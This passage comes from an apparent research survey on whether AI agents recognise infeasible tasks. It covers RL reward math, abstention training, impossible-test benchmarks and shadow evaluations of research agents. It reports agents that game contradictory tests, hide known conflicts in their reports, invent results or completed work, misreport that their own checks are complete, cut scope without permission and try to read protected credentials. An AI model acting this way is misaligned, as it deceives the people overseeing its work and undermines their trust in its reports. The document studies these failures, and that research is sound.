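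Benchmark designers who start from published papers inherit this selection, and those who rerun each method, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did, add a second one. f is then 1 by construction for the score each paper reached, so the resulting tasks can't test how an agent handles an impossible task.

Announcements by AI companies are similarly selective. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if it tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000.

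The choice of problems matters even when a company gives a total. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45%, about five times the rate in October. A list fixed in advance avoids this difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps such a list of open problems in mathematics, and its *About FrontierMath* describes the list as a "denominator" for judging how common the impressive results are. Mathematicians chose the problems because they were interesting, so a success rate on the list would still not apply to ordinary research questions.

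### Four kinds of failure

The counts so far lump together failures that call for very different responses. The table separates them:

| Failure | Example | What would turn it into a success |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | Proving a claim that has a counterexample | Only a different target |
| Impossible within budget | A proof that needs weeks of computing, attempted in three hours | More time, more computing or a better model |
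| Possible but not worth it | A change that improves a model but slows it by almost 40% | A cheaper version, or a user who values the gain more |
| Badly executed | A paper that reports experiments nobody ran | Doing the work properly |

The slow model is a real case from Narang and colleagues' experiments. They replaced the network's final step with a *mixture of softmaxes*, a weighted blend of several predictions. This improved results but made the model slower, so whether the idea failed depends on what computing time costs.

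Lee and colleagues tested nine agents on 15 open research directions. The scientists who proposed the directions believed that each could lead to a publication if carried out well. Each agent wrote a paper on every direction, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. An honesty check failed 114 of them, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The papers were badly executed, so the directions may still be sound. But some may be hopeless, since nobody has yet carried them out properly and a scientist's belief that an idea will work is weak evidence, as the A/B tests show.

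The cause of a single failure can be hard to identify. When HybridNorm failed to train on the larger model, it broke down at a similar point each time, and the failure matched a known weakness of that kind of design, so it was probably not bad luck. Zhao and colleagues say different training settings might have worked. If so, the failure came from execution or budget, and finding out which would take more runs of about three days each.

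### What share of infeasible tasks a test can justify

A task is infeasible if nobody can reach its target with the resources given. That covers what is impossible in principle and what is impossible within the budget. It leaves out results that aren't worth the cost and work that somebody did badly, so a count of failed ideas will usually overstate the infeasible share. Here are the counts side by side:

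| Ideas counted | What counted as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 newer Transformer changes (Zhao and colleagues) | No apparent gain, up to no corrected gain that trains stably at 3 billion parameters | 68–95% |
| A/B tests at software companies | No improvement in the intended measure | 67–92% |
| Registered reports in psychology | First hypothesis not supported | 56% |
| About 4,000 open mathematics problems (OpenAI) | No reported progress, or no full solution | 91–94% |

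The mathematics figure is the least useful here because nearly all of those failures may come from one model's budget. The other three figures are relevant to tasks that name a single idea, such as "make this change to the network beat the baseline". The infeasible share would be 28% if half of the failures behind the lowest count were fixable, and above 90% if hardly any of those behind the highest count were. A designer could therefore defend any estimate from about 30% to 90% for such tasks, a range that includes the 70% assumed in the productivity calculation.

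Most benchmarks let the agent choose its own method, so the share of infeasible tasks should be lower, because only one approach has to work. Suppose a task has ten independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. All ten fail with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If each has only a 5% chance, all ten fail about 60% of the time. Real approaches to the same task tend to fail for shared reasons, such as a dataset with nothing left to learn from it, which raises the infeasible share again. A range of 10% to 60% seems reasonable for open-ended tasks, but it is based on invented numbers rather than data.

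With ranges this wide, a single mixture would be hard to defend. A designer could run the test at two shares, say 30% and 80%, and report the results on feasible and infeasible tasks separately, so that readers can weight them by whatever share they think is realistic. Running two mixtures would also show whether agents give up sooner after several impossible tasks in a row, provided they remember earlier tasks. The designer also has to decide whether to tell the agents the share. Payne and Duggan's volunteers worked longer on unsolvable puzzles when they were told that a solution was likely, and an agent that isn't told the share has to guess it.

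## Whether agents expect every task to have a solution

An agent that has to guess whether a task is feasible can rely on little besides its instructions and training. Much of that training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In its usual form, this training rewards solving a problem but never rewards correctly reporting that it has no solution.

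### When every attempt fails

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula for an attempt's *advantage*, which is its score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

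Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and earns a reward of 1 on two attempts and 0 on the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model learns nothing from such a group, except through a term that some versions include to keep the model close to its starting point.

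Now suppose that one of the eight attempts stops and reports that the task can't be done:

| Group of eight attempts | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution | Advantage of reporting that the task can't be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task, two attempts correct | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Infeasible task, no reward for the report | none possible | 0 | 0 |
| Infeasible task, reward of 1 for the report | none possible | −0.38 | 2.65 |

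Under the ordinary reward, training discourages giving up on feasible tasks and has no effect on infeasible ones, so a model never learns that stopping can be right. If training also rewards reporting that an infeasible task can't be done, one such report among eight attempts is enough to produce a strong signal. If none of the eight attempts reports this, all the rewards are 0 and training again has no effect.

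Groups without any variation in reward are common and waste computing time. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports that in one setup, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed in about 43% of groups. DAPO therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. Adding this step raised its model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50, so developers have a good reason to do it. *NGRPO* (2025) argues, however, that the discarded failures contain usable information.

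The filter can't distinguish an infeasible problem from a hard one. DAPO makes 16 attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail with probability $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. At a 1% success rate, the probability is 85%.

### How developers choose training tasks

Developers also remove infeasible tasks before training starts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection began with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It avoided tasks on which all or most attempts failed, and it treated impossible questions as a defect, partly because they can lead to *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the work).

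For command-line tasks, Reflection required a reference solution to earn full marks in all five runs and a script that does nothing to earn zero every time. It then dropped any task that a strong model couldn't solve within a set number of attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. The remaining tasks have a stronger guarantee of being solvable than those in most of the benchmarks described earlier, because a model has already solved each one. *CodeMidas* (2026) is stricter and keeps only coding tasks that a leading model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

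These filters discard many sound tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audited 125 command-line tasks that every agent had failed. The audit found no defect that would explain the failures in 78, so those tasks may simply be hard. Another 14 had broken reference solutions, 8 ran into infrastructure limits, and 4 could be passed only by exploiting a flaw. Nobody had certified that the remaining 21 had a solution.

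Nearly all the tasks in this kind of training are feasible, so a model can't learn from them that some tasks are infeasible. Companies train models in several stages and publish little about most of them, so a finished model may still have been trained on infeasible tasks at another stage.

### Training and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement finetuning to train each of four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They compared how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions before and after training. All four declined less often afterward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

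They then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which another model had made by deleting or blurring information. In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the task is to find it from the average of the remaining ones. The unanswerable version doesn't give the list's starting point, so many answers fit. A model with ordinary training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained on the mixture answered that it didn't know.

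The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model that it could reply "I don't know". The table shows the results on the unanswerable word problems, along with accuracy on 40 answerable problems from a 2023 competition:

| Model | Declined, ordinary training | Declined, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
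|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

The three larger models learned to decline, and this carried over to factual questions unrelated to mathematics. The smallest model hardly learned to decline until 30% of the problems were unanswerable, when its refusal rate jumped to about 90%.

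The fall in accuracy is steepest on this competition. On a set of 500 other problems, three of the four models lost no accuracy. Some of the loss may be false abandonment, where models decline problems they could have solved, but the accuracy figures don't separate this from wrong answers. The labels may also have contributed. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the supposedly unanswerable problems by hand and found that about 13% were faulty, often because they still had an answer. Training on problems that still have an answer rewards the model for giving up too soon.

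The experiment used an older method, PPO, which compares each reward with a predicted value instead of a group average. All-zero groups therefore can't fully explain the lost refusals. The more likely cause is that ordinary training never rewards a refusal.

Later studies trained models with GRPO and got similar improvements. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used the same unanswerable problems and required the model to decline, then name the missing information or ask for it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that training on questions with missing premises didn't harm performance on 450 olympiad-level math problems, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable.

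Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models reasoned for longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while people spent about the same effort on both. This fits Wang's finding that models write more when they fail. They introduced a reward that encouraged models to work out quickly whether a question contained enough information, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

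These are all small models that answer single questions. Nobody seems to have run the same before-and-after comparison on a large agent, so the claim that training makes agents persist with infeasible tasks is inferred from small models and from how the reward works.

### Questions with no possible answer

*BSBench* (Erziev, 2025) tested finished models on 40 questions that a person with high-school knowledge can recognize as having no answer. Twenty-five are mathematical, such as a request for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. Others require breaking a law of nature, such as travelling from the Earth to the Sun in two seconds. A language model judged whether each reply clearly stated that the request was impossible. Every model tested failed to state this clearly on a substantial share of the questions.

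Erziev also altered a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions by replacing the correct option with "There is no correct answer", which became the right answer. Average scores dropped by around 50%. A second version used a meaningless phrase instead, so no option was right. In one reply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the closest option was still inaccurate and that the question might contain an error, but chose that option anyway.

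That reply counted as a failure, though the model had spotted the problem. The prompt asked for a letter, which left no place for an objection. Erziev acknowledges that the test is small and covers few models and prompts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was tested as an agent.

### Removing the tools a task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, ran a larger test on agents. They started with 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks in which an agent calls tools from a fixed list, for example to look up a customer's order. Three models attempted the tasks. If every successful run on a task had used a certain tool, the team took that tool off the list. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be infeasible.

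Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) could not be done with the remaining tools. In 8 of the 15 faulty tasks, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

Nine models then attempted the infeasible tasks. The instructions told them to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient, to reply "STOP" if they weren't, and not to rely on workarounds or their own knowledge. The rate of false continuation still ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. On the customer-service benchmark, which has the longest chains of steps, one model continued with 99.1% of the infeasible tasks.

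Being good at the original tasks didn't help models much in recognizing infeasible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6%, but carried on with 54.6% of the infeasible ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 51.1% of the original tasks. Its caution may partly explain the lower rate, because wrongly stopping on a feasible task also counts as a failure.

Larger models weren't consistently better either. False continuation fell with size among the Qwen3.5 models but rose from the second-largest Llama 3.1 model to the largest. Reasoning before acting improved two mid-sized Qwen models by 14.6 percentage points each and made the largest one slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences between families to how the developers trained them, a plausible explanation that they didn't test.

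The team also split the work between two models, a planner that breaks the task into steps and an executor that carries them out. They report a fall in false continuation from 54.6% to 17.5%. The first figure is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone, and the second is for the same model carrying out plans by GPT-5.5. That comparison changes who makes the decision as well as how the work is organised, and GPT-5.5 alone was already at 23.5%. It is fairer to compare each model with itself:

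| Model | False continuation, working alone | False continuation, as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

All four improved as planners, and the two that had done worst alone became the best. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because a planner has to list the capabilities a task requires before any tool is called, which exposes any that are missing.

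But the two-model systems were run only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would score a perfect 0%. Qwen3.5-122B's 2.6% may reflect good judgement or a tendency to reject tasks too readily, and there is no way to tell which without runs on feasible tasks.

It is also unclear what the models did when they carried on. For each model, Cheng and colleagues give the number of infeasible tasks it supposedly completed correctly, and this equals the number of tasks on which it failed to stop. Either the models got the right answer every time they carried on, or the count includes failed runs. The second seems more likely because the team also reports the cost of runs that carried on and failed.

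They examined 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had answered directly without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. Much of this false continuation therefore came from models ignoring instructions and answering quickly, rather than from long, hopeless searches.

The waste was correspondingly small. Runs that carried on until they failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as runs that stopped, but no run lasted more than ten turns. In the workload calculated earlier, by contrast, an agent spent 20 hours on each infeasible research task.

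### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a task is infeasible, an agent can also submit something that only looks like a solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in programming with *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written specification. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions gave priority to the specification, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating.

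On tasks involving real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On small self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed 2.9%.

The wording of the instructions affected cheating much more on small problems than on larger software tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the small problems with contradictory tests when its instructions were to follow the specification and pass all the tests. With instructions to stop and explain any flawed test, its rate fell to 1%. The same change lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from above 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

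Agents cheated more when they could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, cheating on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while the success rate on the original, feasible tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Feedback helps an agent fix real mistakes, but repeated attempts also give it more chances to cheat when honest ones keep failing.

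In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested five newer models on 20 short programming tasks they had written, each with four valid tests and one that contradicted the specification. They ran each model 120 times. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Two models added later cheated in 69% and 100% of their runs.

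The tasks and instructions differed too much between these figures and the earlier ones to conclude that Claude models have improved while OpenAI's have got worse. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted once all tests passed, which gave them two conflicting aims. When they added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, all seven models stopped cheating, in all 280 runs. At least on these short tasks, most of the cheating came from unclear priorities.

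The reasoning of the three models that cheated in the main experiment is better evidence of what agents expect. The models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of the runs, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its multiple-choice question, they submitted an answer anyway. An agent may therefore carry on with an infeasible task without believing that it is feasible, perhaps because it sees no acceptable way to end the task.

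### Giving agents a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues tested this by letting an agent that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The 54% rate already came under the strict instructions, which told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test. But the setup returned test failures and required another submission until a fixed number of turns had passed, so the agent could not stop. This may be why the exit had a much larger effect than the wording. The exit also slightly lowered performance on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes used it when a solution existed.

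Other experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Gomez of eight models, in which a structured way to report problems lowered the rate of reward hacking from 23.6% to 15.0%. A written policy against hacking lowered the rate to 9.7%, and the two together lowered it to 5.3%, with six of the eight models no longer hacking.

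*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at obstacles that an agent discovers only while working. The researchers took 102 feasible software repairs and introduced one of twelve faults, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to edit. Some faults need outside help, while others clear if the agent tries again. An agent therefore does badly if it gives up at the first error or if it never gives up.

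For each fault that doesn't clear on its own, the team defined in advance which observations would establish it. With the locked folder, the agent has to see its edit fail and then either check who owns the folder or fail to change the permissions. Agents reached this point after an average of about 7.5 of their 80 allowed steps.

When a fault needed outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show that it did, but about a third still used up their budget. Every detected unsafe action, such as trying to read protected credentials, came after the run had gathered that evidence. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool made almost no difference for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it, and it led to a few premature handoffs on tasks that would have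 recovered.

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards completion. The effect of the tool is consistent with this, since its presence signals that not finishing is an acceptable result. But they compared already trained models with and without the tool, and did not vary the training itself. Their evidence also shows that the decisive facts were available to the agent, but not that it had drawn the right conclusion from them.

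### Obstacles that an agent can see

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates tasks whose defect is visible in the instructions or starting files from "traps", where the obstacle appears only during the work. *AgentAbstain* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The infeasible tasks of Cheng and colleagues and of Zhong and colleagues have visible defects, because an agent can compare the list of tools with the task, or the tests with the specification, before starting work. The infeasible tasks of Chen and colleagues are traps, but an agent can still discover that they are infeasible with a few easy checks.

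A research dead end usually can't be settled this way. If the earlier solver starts with a 50% belief that the task has a solution and a success rate of 0.1 per hour, its belief falls to 38% after five hours of failure and 27% after ten. The belief never reaches zero, and no single failure is decisive. A locked folder, by contrast, lowers the belief from near certainty to almost nothing in one or two steps.

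Experimental results are also noisier than error messages. A new training method may appear to fail because of an unlucky random seed, a bug or a badly chosen setting. The agent then has to consider that the method may have no effect, and models may be slow to think of this. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that every language model they tested proposed such "no effect" hypotheses far less often than human authors did.

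The rates above therefore don't transfer to research in either direction. An agent that fails to notice a missing tool will probably also overlook a subtler dead end, but one that reports the missing tool at once may still work for days on a hopeless idea. An agent that has learned to report defects readily might also drop good ideas after the first bad result.

The training remedy is also harder to apply to research. Shi and colleagues could reward the right refusals because they had information removed from some problems and knew which ones. Research ideas don't come with labels for whether they can work, and getting those labels would take experiments on the scale of the Transformer retests.

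## What agents do with open questions that have no reference answer

In the tests above, a designer planted the obstacles and knew which tasks were infeasible. Two evaluations from 2026 instead gave agents real research questions and plenty of time, with no reference solution to grade against. One used questions that people had answered but not yet published the answers to, and the other used questions nobody had tried before.

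### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

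The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers' authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer and hand work to subagents. For each question, it had web access, rented GPUs, $3,000 of model credit and five days, which the team later extended to six.

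The Personas question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN question was about models that read some labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows, such as a diagnosis from a row of test results. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The detector couldn't use labels for the new rows, and it had to exploit something specific to this type of model.

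The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, giving the Personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU machines without help, so engineering wasn't the problem. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

### How the TabPFN agent gave up

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches to building a detector and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after testing them mostly on data it had artificially altered. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of trying another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

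The agent spent much of the remaining time defending that conclusion. It took the draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject", and repeated the experiments on a second model. When the second model's results briefly seemed to reverse the finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

Viet Nguyen, the human paper's lead author, called the agent's reasoning a "proof by example". Six failures prove little, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that a working detector exists and that, if one does, each approach has a 20% chance of finding it. After six failures, the agent should still be about 70% sure. If weak experiments reduce each approach's chance to 10%, it should be about 83% sure.

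The agent's own final AI review included this criticism, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out an advantage from others. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents usually answered such objections by adding caveats or narrowing their claims.

The agent may have been right to reject all six approaches, even though its evidence was weak. Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent tested, such as how the model's attention is spread over the labelled rows, don't work in practice. If so, the agent's mistake was to stop looking for other approaches.

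### The answer people found

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called CALD. The paper has the same four authors and question as the unpublished TabPFN paper, so it is almost certainly the same work, though it may have changed since the agent's run.

CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own earlier predictions on the new batch while still giving the right answers on a small set of labelled rows from the familiar population. If the new batch resembles the familiar rows, these aims conflict, and the error on the labelled rows stays high. If the batch is different, the model can satisfy both aims more easily, and the error falls. CALD first repeats this procedure on batches from the familiar population, and raises an alarm if a new batch produces a lower error than about 95% of them did.

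Nguyen and colleagues tested it on seven datasets where the change in the data harmed accuracy. The better of two versions caught at least 99% of the harmful batches on six of them and 71% on the seventh. The version for TabPFN itself did worse, catching only 19% and 46% of harmful batches on two of the seven. Both versions also raised false alarms more than 90% of the time on two datasets where the change did little or no harm. The mathematical guarantee covers only severe changes, and none of the ten datasets they checked met its condition.

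The answer is therefore a partial yes, and part of the agent's paper still holds. The agent had also concluded, correctly, that no detector could catch *concept shift*, in which the new rows look the same as before but their correct labels have changed. A detector that sees only the rows has no evidence of that change, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude concept shift as well. But their results contradict the agent's other conclusion, that a detector gains nothing from looking inside the model. CALD balanced catching harmful changes against ignoring harmless ones better than the 15 other methods it was compared with.

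The agent's instructions even mentioned CALD's main ingredients. They included the option of adjusting the last part of the model at the time of use, and named two earlier detectors that work by making a model disagree with itself.

### How much the questions guaranteed

CALD shows that the TabPFN question had a worthwhile answer, whereas a researcher starting a new project doesn't know whether their question has one. But this is a weaker guarantee than a reference solution provides. Kirgis and colleagues don't report running the human method within the agent's budget, and the human authors worked for much longer and used far more GPU time on training. The two human papers were also still under submission, so nobody yet knew whether they would meet the conference standard.

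The TabPFN question implied a stronger guarantee of feasibility. The task was to design a detector, and according to the background, a detector that ignored these models' special features would miss useful signal. The agent still concluded that the task was impossible. So agents may carry on with infeasible tasks in short tests and still give up on a feasible research question.

The Personas question was more open to a negative answer. It required a method for changing traits through the weights, but it also included whether the traits were independent and whether they affected other behaviour, and a yes or a no on either point would have been informative. The human-written paper, *Persona Cartography* (2026), reached a positive result. It uses five standard traits from human psychology and trains small add-on modules that strengthen or weaken each one. According to its summary, simple arithmetic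 on the modules can scale, reverse and combine their effects.

The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it narrowed its work on weak evidence. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from the first method, so it committed to that method and ignored the other two. It had also dropped its most ambitious claim, that trained traits would carry over to untrained behaviour, after one early test found no effect.

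A later comparison with a rival technique overturned the paper's main claim, and a final nine-hour experiment on a new method failed. David Africa, one of the human authors, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

### Unspent money and no way to withdraw

The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, though both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. The leftover credit had no other use, so another attempt would have cost them almost nothing. Under the stopping rule, the threshold c/(rV) falls towards zero as the cost c does, so a solver in this position should keep trying until the deadline unless it is nearly certain that nothing will work.

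Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. A loop restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. This time the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of the allotted time left. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and began a larger test of one candidate only when little was left. It found a dataset with a real change in population, which the first agent had hardly used, but it also ended with a negative finding. Spending more of the budget didn't help because the agent left too little of it for testing.

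Both setups required the agent to produce a paper and gave it no way to withdraw. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the first TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. In the programming tests described earlier, agents cheated less when they could hand back a flawed task. Here the agents didn't cheat even without that option. The team found no significant misrepresentation in either paper, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported results.

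A negative paper may have been the most honest way for the agent to finish. If the agent could have submitted a short note on its six failed approaches, it would have had less reason to claim that every approach must fail. But no run included that option, so its effect is unknown.

### Fifteen directions nobody had tried

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists for research directions that followed from their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Most of the 15 directions are in physics, chemistry and materials science, and three are in machine learning for science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data and had no time limit. The team relaunched an agent up to five times if its submission was incomplete.

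A submission has to meet three conditions. It must be honest, it must include all the required files and records, and it must achieve what the scientist defined as success. As mentioned earlier, none of the 135 submissions met all three. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed each check:

| Agent | Honest | Complete | Met at least 90% of the success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
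| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can meet the first two conditions whatever the science turns out to be, because it can always report accurately what it did and save its records. Yet most submissions failed on honesty and 128 had inadequate files or records, failures that an impossible research goal can't explain.

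Nobody had shown that a submission could meet the success criteria for these tasks. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists what a good follow-up would have to achieve, had Claude Opus 5 turn the answers into detailed tasks and rubrics, and collected 112 corrections from the scientists. In one task, the draft asked for faster results on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The corrected version gives its top rating only to a method that achieves the results on at least four of the five with at most half the measurements. These thresholds make grading clearer, but they don't come from an experiment in which a method met them.

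One unattainable criterion is enough to fail every submission. If a rubric has 20 criteria and each has an independent 95% chance of being attainable, all 20 are attainable only 36% of the time. The 12 submissions that met at least 90% of their criteria suggest that much of what the scientists asked for was attainable, but the criteria they missed could be either difficult or impossible.

### Whether an honest negative result could pass

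About half of the directions are exploratory. Two examples are how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate and whether an added interaction lets a model of a quantum chip reproduce the behaviour of plasma. A careful "no" would answer the second question, and it could pass if the success criteria are based on the quality of the test rather than its outcome.

Other directions require an improvement. In one, the agent has to replace the hand-built description of an atom's surroundings in a model of metals with a learned one, and the new model must be at least as accurate as the old one. An agent that showed convincingly that learned descriptions are worse would fail this requirement. Some of the task's minimum requirements don't depend on the result, such as testing the model on at least one more metal. But Lee and colleagues count a rubric item as passed only when it gets the highest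 rating, so an honest report of a modest or negative result would probably still lose points there.

This affects how to read their audit of agents' behaviour. They inspected 64 runs by hand and found *insufficient backtracking* in 34, their term for when an agent recognises that it has missed a requirement, then documents the shortfall or settles for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix the problem. They add that the fault is the decision to stop pursuing the objective, not the negative finding itself. But stopping is a mistake only if the agent could have reached the objective with a reasonable amount of further work.

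In their own example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the older one in one comparison and lost in another. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method needed too much data and did worse on all three additional materials, then wrote the paper. This may have been false abandonment, or the agent may have been right to stop because the target was infeasible. CALD settles that question for the TabPFN run, but there is no equivalent here. The 34 runs therefore show how often agents stopped short, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

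A more common problem, found in 58 of the 64 runs, was that agents were too lenient in checking their own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished and missed four that had never started. In 21 of the 64 runs, agents reduced the scope of the work without permission.

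The two evaluations reached very different conclusions about Claude Opus 4.8's honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation, while Lee and colleagues failed all 15 of its submissions on honesty and found false claims of completed work in nine. Part of the gap comes from Lee and colleagues' stricter check, which fails a submission for a single mismatch between paper and code. The tasks may also have contributed. The TabPFN agent could change its claim to fit its results, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* had a fixed list of requirements and no accepted way to drop one. As with the contradictory programming tests, this may encourage false claims, but neither evaluation varied the requirements to test that.

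### Giving up without starting again

Unlike the agents that kept working on tasks with missing tools, these agents dropped ideas early, on weak evidence and with most of their budget unspent. Dropping an idea early helps only if the agent uses the time for something better. The TabPFN agent abandoned its question too early, after spending about a tenth of its six days looking for a detector. It also persisted too long with the substitute, spending most of the remaining time on a paper that its own reviewers kept rejecting.

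The stopping rule for several approaches also recommends leaving each one fairly soon, but only so that the solver can try another. Six approaches in 14 hours is a little over two hours each, which may be reasonable when new ideas are easy to come up with. Wu's policy would also return to some of the dropped approaches. The TabPFN agent stopped without trying another approach or returning to a dropped one. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

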